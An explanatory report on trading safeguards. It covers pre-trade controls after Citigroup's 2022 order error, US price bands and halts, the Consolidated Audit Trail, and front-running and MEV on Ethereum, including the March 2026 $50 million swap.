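In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 covers brokers that have direct access to an exchange or provide it to clients. They must have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear mistaken because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The size check can apply to each order or to all orders over a short period. Checking the combined size is better suited to a basket, where hundreds of individually acceptable orders can add up to far too large a total. The broker has to control these checks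 itself, so it can't let a client bypass them to trade faster.

The EU and UK rules come from MiFID II, an EU law on financial markets that applied from 2018 and that the UK kept after leaving the EU. The FCA summarises what it requires of firms that trade by algorithm:

| Requirement | What it is for | Citigroup on 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price (price collars) | Stop orders priced too far from the market | PTE had no hard block on price |
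| Limits on value and volume | Stop orders that are too large | Limits on single orders, but none on the whole basket |
| Limits on the number of messages | Stop a program that sends orders too fast | Worked, and suspended most of the orders |
| Testing before use | Find faults before they reach the market | The bank tested each system separately |
| Real-time monitoring | Let staff catch what the limits miss | Staff didn't act on the alerts |
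| A kill switch | Cancel all unfilled orders immediately | The trader needed several attempts |

The notices don't explain why the first attempts to cancel failed, or whether the trader was using the bank's kill switch or an ordinary cancel button. In 2018, Citigroup's auditors warned that the bank might not be able to properly monitor staff's use of the kill switch.

The rules require suitable limits but let firms choose the numbers. This makes sense because an order that is routine for a large bank could ruin a small firm. But a firm can have a limit for everything and still set limits too high, as Citigroup did with its $2 billion limit for a single share. Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million three days after the crash. Within two weeks, it had also introduced a $4 billion limit for baskets in London, extended the daily-volume limit to orders for algorithms, and returned the price-move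 threshold to 5%.

Regulators mostly judge a firm's choices after something has gone wrong. The FCA fined Citigroup's London company £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's enforcement action was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined the bank's German company €13 million. That company had outsourced its controls to London but remained responsible for them, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The exchanges in Stockholm and Helsinki imposed smaller fines.

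### The FCA's 2025 review

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade their own money by algorithm, as most HFTs do. It reported that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on their own servers, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. Firms' assessments of their own compliance had also improved since a similar review in 2018.

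The weaknesses had more to do with people and paperwork. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well enough to challenge the traders. Some firms tested their algorithms in too few market conditions, and those that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' tests. The FCA asked two of the firms to formally confirm that they were making the necessary improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

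The finding that all ten firms had adequate controls is encouraging but not conclusive. The FCA relied largely on the firms' own assessments and documents, backed up by data requests and meetings. In November 2020, Citigroup's auditors had also judged the automatic pre-trade checks and the monitoring of alerts in its electronic trading business to be effective, but 18 months later the same business failed to act on 284 alerts. The review also didn't cover banks like Citigroup, where a person can start a very large order by hand.

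### What a person can check before the order goes out

The trader had more than two and a half minutes between typing the order and releasing it. During that time, none of the order had reached the market, so other firms' programs could not react to it, and the trader could have cancelled it at no cost. Conditions for stopping an order are never this good once it has started to trade.

The trader failed despite these conditions because each check relied on the same person to confirm something that person already believed. Somebody who is sure that an order is for $58 million will look for 58 million on the screen without checking whether it is there for the right reason. A stronger check would have made the trader enter the intended value again so that the software could compare it with the basket. Citigroup could also have required a colleague's approval for any basket above $100 million,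 the level at which the soft block already applied. The colleague would have had no reason to expect 58 million, but with dozens of baskets to approve each day, might soon have started approving them without looking closely.

A hard block should stop an order for $444 billion of shares, since rejecting it requires no judgement. Smaller mistakes are harder to catch. If a trader meant to sell $500,000 of shares and typed that number into the wrong box, the basket would be worth about $3.8 billion, just under the limit that Citigroup introduced after the crash. The average order in the basket would be for $11 million, far below the new limit for a single stock. The algorithm would spread the sales over the day, so the damage would probably be much smaller, but only a person who knew what the order was for could tell that it was wrong.

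A check for typing mistakes also can't help when the sender intended the order. Waddell & Reed meant to sell 75,000 contracts in 2010, so a prompt to confirm that number would have changed nothing. Someone needed to ask whether the market could absorb the order that afternoon, and what the algorithm should do if it couldn't.

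## US rules after 2010: automatic trading halts and records read afterwards

Exchanges can limit an order's effect on the price, whether or not the order is a mistake. After the crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges and regulators introduced automatic halts to do this. They also began building a database of orders so that investigators could work out more quickly what had happened.

The exchanges proposed the first halts within two weeks of the May 6, 2010 crash. In her Senate testimony, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, SEC chair Schapiro (2010) described a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price had moved more than 10% in five minutes. This pause could begin only after somebody had traded at the bad price, whereas its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, blocks such trades. The SEC approved Limit Up-Limit Down as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent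 in April 2019.

### One share's fall, step by step

Limit Up-Limit Down uses a price band around a reference price, which is the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. The two companies that run the consolidated public data feeds calculate the reference price and publish the band. They keep each reference price for at least 30 seconds and replace it only if the new average differs by at least 1%.

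| Previous closing price | Members of the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes, and busier funds | Other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% either way | 10% either way |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

Some of these percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25.00. It can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose somebody now sends a very large order to sell it:

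| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The share trades at $25.00. |
| 11:00:20 | The seller has used up every bid down to $23.75, and the lowest offer is now $23.75. A "limit state" begins. Lower bids may appear on the feed, but nobody can trade with them. |
| 11:00:35 | Fifteen seconds have passed, and 8,000 of the shares offered at $23.75 remain unsold. The exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on all US markets. |
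| 11:05:35 | The listing exchange holds an auction. Buyers have had time to send orders, and the share reopens at $24.40. |

If buyers had taken all the shares offered at $23.75 within the 15 seconds, or the seller had cancelled the offer, trading would have continued without a pause. The listing exchange can extend a pause by another five minutes.

Most limit states end without a trading pause. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a day. Programs probably resolve most of the limit states that don't lead to a pause, much as they probably sent most of the orders during CME's five-second pause in 2010. A five-minute pause gives people a real chance to look for news, telephone a client and decide on a price.

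Trading pauses are rare in the shares that pension funds trade most. Shares of the thousand or so largest companies together had roughly one pause every two or three days in 2025. About 65% of all pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more.

A separate rule covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day at any hour. The SEC revised this rule when it approved the price bands, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. Under the old version, the market kept trading on 6 May 2010 even though the Dow was down 9.16% at its lowest. The S&P 500 fell more than 7% that afternoon, so today's rule would have stopped trading, but only near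 the bottom of the fall.

### Crashes too small or too slow for a pause

Most mini flash crashes are too small to reach the bands. Nanex's definition requires a movement of only 0.8%, and the Goldman Sachs crash of 2008 was 1.6%. Even a fall that reaches the band causes no pause if the price recovers within 15 seconds. The bands still help in the fastest crashes, because the exchanges' software automatically blocks trades outside them. A sweep order in the $25 share can't trade below $23.75, even if its sender set a lower price limit.

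The bands also limit the speed of a fall more than its size. Suppose a share drops by 1% every minute and trades evenly throughout. The average price over the last five minutes is then about 2.5% above the latest price, and the gap might reach 4% because the reference price is replaced with a delay. The share can therefore lose 18% in 20 minutes without touching a 5% band or being paused. A fund's execution algorithm could in principle cause such a fall by selling at a steady rate.

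In 2010, the Dow fell about 5.5% in its worst five minutes. Many large companies' shares would probably have stayed inside a 5% band, since the average price used to set the band would have been falling too. The bands would have made far more difference in extreme cases such as Accenture, whose shares fell from about $40 to one cent in a few minutes. With the bands, trading would have had to stop at around $38.

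The price bands do not cover options or futures. Waddell & Reed could send the same order today, and only CME Group's own safeguards would limit the futures price.

### 24 August 2015

The bands were tested hardest on a Monday morning in 2015, after share prices had fallen around the world. In the first 15 minutes of trading, more than a fifth of S&P 500 stocks fell to at least 10% below their previous close, according to an SEC staff note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. There were 1,278 trading pauses that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025.

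InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. These 327 products paused more than three times each on average, while about 80% of exchange-traded products didn't pause at all.

An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because market makers compare the two and trade on the difference. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. On 24 August, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used safeguards against a sell-off that delayed the start of trading there in nearly half of the funds' underlying shares.

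Suppose a fund share represents one share in each of ten companies. On Friday, each company's share was worth $10, so the fund share was worth $100. On Monday, six of the companies open at $9.50. The other four haven't opened, and a market maker thinks their shares could be worth anywhere from $8.00 to $9.50 each, which puts the fund share between $89 and $95. The market maker can't yet sell shares in those four companies to offset its risk, so it bids only $88. Investors whose stop orders sell at that price get $7 less than the fund share is worth if the four companies turn out to be worth $9.50 a share.

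Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said that some funds had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Missing share prices can't fully explain this. A large fund that holds Nasdaq companies was also extremely volatile, although every share listed on Nasdaq opened on schedule. Two funds that track the S&P 500 also traded at different prices, although missing prices for the same 500 companies should have affected both. Market makers may also have feared that trading in a fund would pause just after they bought it, leaving them unable to sell.

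The bands made some funds' problems worse. If a fund opened without a trade, the rules at that time set its reference price at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Suppose the invented fund is worth $93 but opens with a low bid of $60 and an offer of $100. The midpoint is $80. Bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes, so the fund could trade between $72 and $88. The upper limit blocked investors willing to pay $92, and trading in the fund paused because its price was recovering.

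The exchanges changed several rules afterwards. Since 2016, a share or fund that opens without a trade has used its previous closing price as its first reference price. Katten, a law firm, noted that the SEC's staff had drawn attention to the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges, and since 2017 the other exchanges have had to wait for the listing exchange to reopen a share. According to Markets Media's *Short Take Limit Up Limit Down for Life* (2018), the exchanges also asked to end the double-width bands at the opening. They ended them after the SEC made the rules permanent. The NYSE hired the consultancy McKinsey to help with its own review, *Strengthening U.S. equity*, and stopped accepting stop orders in 2016. Brokers can still monitor the price and send a sale when it reaches an investor's chosen level, so the change removed less automatic selling than it might seem.

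### Do halts calm a market?

The exchanges and FINRA, which are the members of the LULD Plan, wrote in a letter to the SEC that the bands have reduced the harm from sudden price movements and mistaken trades. This is plausible for the most extreme trades, which the bands make impossible. It is much harder to know whether a pause leads to a better price than uninterrupted trading. The yearly reports count pauses but don't estimate what would have happened without them.

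The market-wide halts were tested more clearly in March 2020, when they stopped trading on four days as the pandemic spread. An industry group reviewed those days and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group included the exchanges that run the halts, so it was partly judging its own members' work.

One argument against halts is that they can cause the fall they are meant to interrupt. A fund that plans to sell over the next half hour may sell immediately if it fears that a halt will stop it from selling later. If many funds do this as the price nears the threshold, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. The effect should be at least as strong for programs as for people, because the price bands are public and a program can calculate exactly how close the price is to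 the next one.

The best-known apparent case of traders rushing to sell before a halt was in China. In January 2016, it began halting trading for 15 minutes when its main index of large companies fell 5%, and ending trading for the day when the index fell 7%. The index reached both levels on the first day. Three days later it reached both again, with only a few minutes of trading between the first halt and the second. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Traders had good reason to hurry, because a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. But Chinese shares kept falling that month without the rule, so some of the selling would have happened anyway.

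The US thresholds of 7% and 13% are further apart, which should weaken the effect. Many limit states also end without a pause, which is reassuring because it shows that buyers usually arrive, or sellers withdraw, once a share has reached its band. But fear of a pause could still have helped to push the share there.

A halt can also move selling elsewhere. In 2010, the NYSE automatically slowed trading in a share after a large price movement so that its market makers could look for buyers, while other exchanges continued at full speed. Schapiro told the Senate that some people blamed the slowdown for sending orders to exchanges with fewer bids, while others thought it had attracted buyers. The SEC hadn't yet decided who was right. Limit Up-Limit Down avoids the problem for any one share by stopping trading in it everywhere in the US at once. But an investor who can't sell an ETF can still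 sell futures, or another fund with the same holdings, and arbitrageurs will then sell the underlying shares.

### Bands for the night

The price bands were designed for the hours from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but several US exchanges now have permission to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. The SEC says the exchanges plan to run the public data feeds from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, with an hour's break each night.

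In August 2026 the SEC approved simpler price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., due to begin on 6 December. Under its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the listing exchange will set the bands once each evening from the official close and the last ordinary trade before 7:45 p.m. For most shares, the lower band will be 20% below the lower of these two prices, and the upper band will be 20% above the higher one.

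If the $25 share closes at $25.00 and drops to $22.00 after poor results, it can trade anywhere from $17.60 to $30.00 all night, a range about five times as wide as its daytime band. The 8% fall that followed Citigroup's mistaken order in Sweden would be well within that range, and order books are likely to be thinner at night than they were on the morning of that order.

Trading doesn't pause automatically when a share's price reaches a band at night. The listing exchange may halt the share if it thinks it necessary, and the share then can't reopen until the night session is over. Wide bands and few halts make sense when a company has published real news, because a narrow band would stop its price from adjusting. They offer much less protection against a crash caused by a large order in a market with few other orders, which may be over before the exchange can decide on a halt.

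Neither set of bands covers 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or the hours just after 4 p.m. The exchanges set no bands for the early morning because many companies publish results then. Henrichs and colleagues found that mini flash crashes are common just after the close, so at least some of them happen when no band applies.

### Who chooses the thresholds

Nobody decides during the day whether the $25 share may trade at $23.70. People made that decision when they chose 5%.

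| Control | Threshold | Who chose it | Who acts when the price reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime price bands | 5% or 10% for most shares | The exchanges and FINRA, with the SEC's approval | Software blocks trades, and the listing exchange must pause the share after 15 seconds |
| Overnight price bands | 20% for most shares | The exchanges and FINRA, with the SEC's approval | Software blocks trades, and the listing exchange may halt the share |
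| Market-wide halts | 7%, 13% and 20% | The exchanges and FINRA, with the SEC's approval | All exchanges stop trading |
| Cancellation of trades on 6 May 2010 | 60% | Exchange officials, after the market had closed | The exchanges cancelled the trades |

A committee with one representative from each of 17 exchanges and FINRA runs the price bands. It concluded that the daytime bands needed no adjustment in 2025, although trading pauses had risen by 22.5% in a year. The committee chose 20% bands for night trading because private trading venues already used that figure. The SEC received no public comments on the proposal, so investors had little visible part in a decision that may matter a lot to them. The exchanges promise to study the first months of night trading and propose better rules.

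The listing exchange also has some discretion during the day. It may pause a share in a "straddle state", which occurs when the best bid is below the lower band while the best offer is still inside the bands, or when the best offer is above the upper band while the best bid is still inside them. More than a million straddle states occurred in 2025, far too many for staff to consider one by one.

### Why the 2010 investigation took almost five months

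The CFTC and the SEC published preliminary findings on 18 May 2010, 12 days after the crash, and their final report on 30 September. The investigation was difficult mostly because of the share market, where more than 17 million trades took place between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the crash.

Regulators had no single record of these trades or of the orders behind them. They could ask brokers for "blue sheets", standard forms that list completed trades but not orders or cancellations. An investigator using them can't see a market maker withdraw its bids, one of the most important things to find out about 6 May. Schapiro said that the existing tools were suited to investigations of a few shares, and that just compiling the data needed to identify large traders often took weeks or longer.

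Better computers had not made it easier to investigate a crash, because there was far more trading to examine. Investigators of the 1987 crash published a report in about three months. Some 600 million NYSE-listed shares had been traded on the main day of that crash, mostly in one or two markets. On 6 May 2010, 10.3 billion were traded across many venues.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders in US shares and listed options. The agency proposed it in 2010 and in 2012 ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build it. They declared it complete in July 2024. The database records when a broker receives an order, where the broker sends it, and every later change, trade or cancellation. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the company that runs the database links these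 records, including those of a large order that a broker has split.

In the earlier example of the buyer on exchanges A and B, an investigator could use these records to find out when the buyer sent each 10,000-share order, which firm cancelled its offer on B, and whether another firm bought there first. Researchers in Canada and London needed special access to regulators' data to learn such things.

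The records are not immediate:

| Deadline, at 8 a.m. | What happens |
|---|---|
| One day after the trades | Exchanges and brokers have sent in their records |
| Two days after | Regulators can read the raw data |
| Three days after | Exchanges and brokers have corrected their errors |
| Six days after | Regulators can read corrected records, with each order's history linked |

This is useless for stopping a crash but far quicker than the three months the SEC needed to assemble its share data in 2010.

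Clock errors limit what the records can show. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, and brokers must keep theirs within 50 milliseconds. Two exchanges' clocks can therefore differ by up to 200 microseconds. That is accurate enough to study reactions within five milliseconds, as in Canada, but not a race between exchanges that takes a few dozen microseconds. Because brokers' clocks are less accurate, the database often can't show which of two firms acted first in the period before their orders reached an exchange.

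The database also leaves out futures. If Waddell & Reed placed its order today, SEC investigators would have good records of what happened to shares, but would still have to combine them with the CFTC's records of the futures sale that set off the fall.

Having the records sooner doesn't guarantee a quick explanation. The SEC's staff used the unfinished database to study the surge in the shares of GameStop, a video-game retailer, in January 2021. They published their report that October, after a longer wait than for the report on the 2010 crash. The GameStop episode lasted weeks and raised different questions, but the comparison suggests that collecting data caused only part of the delay in 2010. Investigators still have to decide which explanations to test, and to interview the people whose firms stopped trading.

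### Cost, privacy and the plan for a takeover

In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The budget was higher partly because the audit trail was designed for about 15 trillion records a year and received 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC has since relaxed its requirements, and the budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

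Some of the savings come from letting the exchanges delete records after three years, and option market makers' quotes after six months. Three years is long enough to explain a crash but may be too short to find a culprit. US authorities accused Navinder Sarao almost five years after the 2010 crash, though his trades were in futures, which this database does not cover.

The original plan was to store investors' names, addresses and social security numbers. Critics objected that this would let the government monitor people who weren't suspected of anything and would attract hackers. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports complaints of "Orwellian" threats to privacy. The SEC dropped these requirements in stages, finishing in January 2026. The database now identifies each customer by a code, and regulators who want a name have to ask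 the broker.

The code should be enough for the first stage of most crash investigations. Kirilenko and colleagues learned a great deal about the 2010 crash by sorting accounts by how they traded. But critics want further cuts. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the American Securities Association, a trade group, cited leaked SEC case files as proof that the agency couldn't keep such data safe. The NYSE has told the SEC that exchanges need the codes to do their own policing.

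FINRA (2026) argues that the audit trail is essential to overseeing the market. A FINRA subsidiary runs the audit trail, so FINRA isn't neutral, but the SEC also says that no other source tracks orders across all the exchanges.

The courts have focused more on who pays for the database. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's formula for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers. FINRA (2025) complained that the proposed replacement didn't address the court's objections. The SEC approved a new formula in March 2026, and opponents challenged it in the same court that month. A separate case in Texas disputes the SEC's power to require the database at all. The judge put that case on hold until July 2026.

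On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would send much the same information directly to the agency, and Congress would pay for the system. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that control would pass from 29 exchanges and associations to the SEC, and the public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

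A single owner would have a stronger reason to control costs than a committee that can pass them on to brokers. But the record of the next crash would then depend on the federal budget, and if Congress provided too little money, the SEC would have to choose which records to give up before knowing which ones an investigation would need.

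## Ethereum: programs that bid against each other to trade ahead of a visible order

US regulators wait days for linked records of stock orders. On Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by thousands of computers, anyone can see a trade within seconds of its completion, and sometimes before it executes. Trading programs can therefore read directly whether a large buyer is in the market and how much it wants to buy.

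### Orders in a public waiting area

To trade on Ethereum, a user signs a transaction and sends it to the network. The network's computers pass it to one another, and it waits in a public area called the mempool until somebody puts it in a block, a batch of transactions in a fixed order. A new block can be added every 12 seconds. While the transaction waits, anyone can see what the user is buying, how much they will spend and the worst price they will accept.

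Many of these trades take place in automated pools instead of order books. A pool is a program that holds two currencies and trades with anybody who asks. The people who deposited the currencies, known as liquidity providers, earn a fee on each trade. A common type of pool sets its price by keeping the product of its two holdings constant:

x × y = k

Here x might be the amount of ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, and y the amount of USDC, a token worth about a dollar. Because the formula is public, a program can calculate exactly how far a waiting order will move the price.

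Whoever assembles a block chooses the order of its transactions and generally gives the best places to those who pay most, so a transaction that arrives later can be placed ahead of an earlier one.

### A sandwich trade

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so their product, k, is 2 billion and one ETH costs $2,000. An investor spends 200,000 USDC. The pool now has 2,200,000 USDC and has to keep 909.1 ETH for k to stay the same, so the investor receives 90.9 ETH.

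In a sandwich trade, a program sees the investor's order in the mempool and pays to have one transaction placed just before it and another just after. Ignoring fees:

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program spends 100,000 USDC | 2,100,000 | 952.4 | The program gets 47.6 ETH |
| The investor spends 200,000 USDC | 2,300,000 | 869.6 | The investor gets 82.8 ETH |
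| The program sells its 47.6 ETH | 2,180,600 | 917.2 | The program gets 119,400 USDC |

The program gains about 19,400 USDC. It can send all three transactions as a bundle that goes through in this order or not at all, so it doesn't risk being left with ETH it can't sell.

At the starting price, 200,000 USDC would have bought 100 ETH. The investor lost 9.1 ETH because the pool was small, and this would have happened even without other traders. The sandwich cost the investor another 8.1 ETH. At $2,000 per ETH, the investor lost about $18,200 to the small pool and $16,200 to the sandwich.

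Someone usually profits from the first loss too. An undisturbed purchase leaves the pool's price at $2,420, so another program can buy 90.9 ETH elsewhere at $2,000 and sell it to the pool for 200,000 USDC, a gain of $18,200. Crypto traders call this back-running, which means trading immediately after someone else. It doesn't hurt the investor, who has already traded. A program that sandwiches the investor gains more than the sandwich costs the investor because it also takes about $3,200 that a back-runner would otherwise have earned.

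### Bidding in public

Programs that detect the same opportunity compete for the right place in the block. In Ethereum's early years, they bid against each other in public by resending their transactions with higher fees. In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded nine months of these auctions from six computers on the network.

One auction took place on 15 November 2018, after somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market price, probably because of a typing mistake. A program could earn about $267 by buying the token cheaply and selling it to that person. Two programs competed to do this, with bids in gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of computation.

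| Seconds after first bid | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 25.10 | |
| 1.6 | | 25.00, then 28.75 |
| 1.7 | 28.81 | |
| 4.9 | 134.02 (wins) | |
| 5.6 | | 133.76 (loses) |
| 13.4 | 7,716 | |
| 13.8 | | 8,856 |

Program A sent 42 bids and program B sent 43. The miner, one of the computers that assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time, used bids from the first six seconds, so the highest bids came too late to matter. Program B would have lost money if its bid of 8,856 gwei had won, because a transaction like the winning one would have cost about 1 ETH at that price and the opportunity was worth only 0.79 ETH.

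Program A paid $5.13 in fees. Program B's transaction failed but still went into the block, which cost its owner about $1.50.

Daian and colleagues found that programs earned more than $6 million from trades in which a single transaction buys and sells at a guaranteed profit. In about 139,000 such trades, the winner kept a median 65% of the revenue after fees. Most of the opportunities attracted no rival bid. The $6 million is a minimum, because the data covered only some exchanges. It leaves out sandwich trades and includes ordinary arbitrage that harmed nobody, so it doesn't measure how much investors lost to front-running.

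Daian and colleagues also worried that if old blocks contained enough profitable opportunities, miners could earn more by rewriting that part of the ledger than by adding new blocks. The researchers called this profit "miner extractable value". The abbreviation MEV, which now stands for "maximal extractable value", has become the usual term for money made by choosing the order of transactions.

### Auctions through block builders

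Most of this bidding now takes place outside the public mempool. Traders called searchers run programs that look for profitable trades and send bundles of transactions to block builders, with a bid for each bundle, as *Boost+* (2026) describes. Builders are firms that assemble complete blocks and bid for the right to supply the next one. The proposer, a computer that the network picks to add that block, sells this right. A go-between called a relay checks the builder's block but hides its contents from the proposer until the proposer has committed to it, so that the proposer can't copy the profitable trades.

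Suppose three searchers want to sandwich the hypothetical investor for a gain of $19,400, and they bid $12,000, $15,000 and $18,000. The builder takes the highest bid and collects another $5,000 from other transactions. It might then offer the proposer $20,000 for the block. If so, the winning searcher keeps $1,400, the builder keeps $3,000 and the proposer receives $20,000. Competition among the searchers has passed most of the investor's loss to the builder and proposer, who never looked at the order.

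Builders still compete on speed. *From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they may submit thousands of bids in 12 seconds, and that the major ones rent space near the relays so they can respond until the last few milliseconds. The business is also concentrated. Five relays handled about 90% of blocks in October 2026, and one builder, Titan, assembled 47.7% of blocks in data from *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026).

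A planned upgrade to Ethereum, called Glamsterdam, would let builders bid to proposers without a relay. In Liu and colleagues' model, a proposer might then delay its choice and reveal early bids to push up the price, and builders would respond by hiding how much they were willing to pay. This would change how builders and proposers share the money, but wouldn't protect an investor whose order is visible.

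### The $50 million swap of March 2026

On 12 March 2026, a trader tried to exchange $50.4 million of USDT, another dollar token, for AAVE, a token issued by the lending service Aave. The trader placed the order on a phone through Aave's website, which passed it to CoW Protocol, where competing programs called solvers look for the best way to fill an order. The winning solver bought 17,958 ETH from a large pool and spent all of it in a pool that held 331.63 AAVE and 17.65 ETH, together worth about $74,000.

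After the small pool received that much ETH, its formula required it to keep only a third of one AAVE token. The pool paid out 331 tokens, and 327 of them, worth about $36,000, reached the trader.

A program then sold 128.57 AAVE, normally worth about $14,000, to the same pool and took out about 17,900 ETH. According to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, it paid 13,087 ETH of this to Titan for the place directly after the swap and kept 4,824 ETH. Competition for that place had cost it almost three-quarters of its gain. Rekt's estimates account for nearly all of the $50.4 million:

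| Who received it | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Titan, the block builder | $33.1 million |
| Searchers' programs | $12.5 million |
| Liquidity providers | $3.5 million |
| Lido, whose validator proposed the block | $1.2 million |
| Aave, in fees it has offered to return | $0.11 million |
| The trader, in AAVE tokens | $0.04 million |

The dollar amounts are rough because analysts converted ETH at different prices. DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for $37,000* gives slightly higher figures for Titan and the programs.

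The proposer's small share is surprising. *SoK* (2026), a survey of MEV research, cites a finding that proposers kept about 90% of the profits and builders the rest. Titan probably had access to the swap, or to the searchers' bids, that other builders lacked, so it had to outbid only ordinary blocks.

### Front-running or thin liquidity?

Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* describes the event as a sandwich, in which the program raised the price of AAVE before the trader bought. But Rekt says that no transaction had touched the small pool beforehand and that the program's transaction came immediately after the trader's.

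Rekt's account is more convincing. The program bought AAVE on another exchange, which wouldn't have changed the price in this pool. Coin Metrics also says that the program did everything in one transaction, which can't come both before and after the trader's. The pool also paid about 331 AAVE, the amount its holdings before the swap imply.

Almost all of the trader's loss came from thin liquidity. Front-running couldn't have cost the trader much, because the order required at least 324.94 AAVE and the pool held fewer than 332. A front-runner could therefore have taken at most about seven tokens, worth less than $800.

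Some of the loss came before the order reached the small pool. The order was too large even for the large pool, so in the first trade, which Rekt calls normal, the trader paid about $2,800 for each ETH when the market price was little more than $2,100. That trade lost about $12 million based on Coin Metrics' figures, or $13.6 million according to Whale Alert's *Trader swaps $50M on Aave but receives just 324 AAVE* (2026).

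Software failures removed some better options. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) reports that other solvers had quoted $5 million to $6 million worth of AAVE, but CoW's system rejected those quotes because of an outdated limit on computation. Another solver later found a better route and won two auctions, but never submitted the trade. Rekt adds that the rejected route would have failed anyway. Even the best quotes implied a loss of about 90%, so the trader needed to split the order over time and across exchanges, as a pension fund would.

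The trader could have stopped the trade when the website warned of a 99.9% price impact, but ticked a box to accept it. Citigroup's trader had likewise overridden warnings about an order thousands of times larger than intended. According to Marc Zeller, who led a group involved in running Aave, an earlier version of the site refused trades that lost more than about 30%, but the new version didn't have this limit. Aave has since added a block at 25%, which users can switch off in the settings.

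### Defences, and how much extraction remains

The simplest defence against a sandwich is a price limit. If the invented investor insists on at least 90 ETH, the program can spend only about 10,600 USDC without making the investor's trade fail. Its gain drops from $19,400 to about $2,200. A tighter limit would reduce the gain further but make the trade more likely to fail because of ordinary price movements.

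A limit set relative to a bad quote still permits a bad trade. In the March swap, the software used the only quote that had passed its checks, about 329 AAVE, and allowed for a result up to 1.21% worse. This protected the trader from front-running, but the quote already included a loss of almost all the money being swapped.

CoW Protocol also settles orders in batches. If one user is selling ETH and another is buying it, they can trade with each other at a single price, and the sequence of trades within the batch doesn't matter. The batch auctions proposed for shares rely on the same idea. But when nobody in the batch wants the other side of a trade, the solver has to use the pools.

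Users can also avoid the mempool by sending transactions privately to builders. Heimbach and colleagues found that the share of Ethereum swaps visible in the mempool fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026. Sandwich attacks on public orders also fell sharply.

| July 2023 to June 2026 | Public orders | Private orders |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches | 1.79 million | 30,607 |
| Programs responsible | 195 | 7, probably with one owner |
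| Share that made money before fees | 98.9% | 91.9% |

The sandwiches on private orders earned only $622,358 before fees and $254,566 after them in three years of trading. They were also placed less precisely. The program's purchase typically came directly before the investor's on public orders, but a median of 58 transactions separated the two on private orders.

The private total is probably too low because Heimbach and colleagues counted only programs that specialised in private orders and had carried out at least 100 sandwiches. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 private sandwiches in November and December 2024 alone, which made $293,786 in profit and cost victims $409,237.

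Users who submit orders privately have to trust whoever handles the order instead of the public network. Some services show private orders to searchers, who bid to trade immediately after them, and the services return part of the money to the user. About 63% of the victims in Heimbach and colleagues' data had orders that appeared in the records of at least one such service. These services are therefore a plausible source of the information about those orders, though the records don't prove it.

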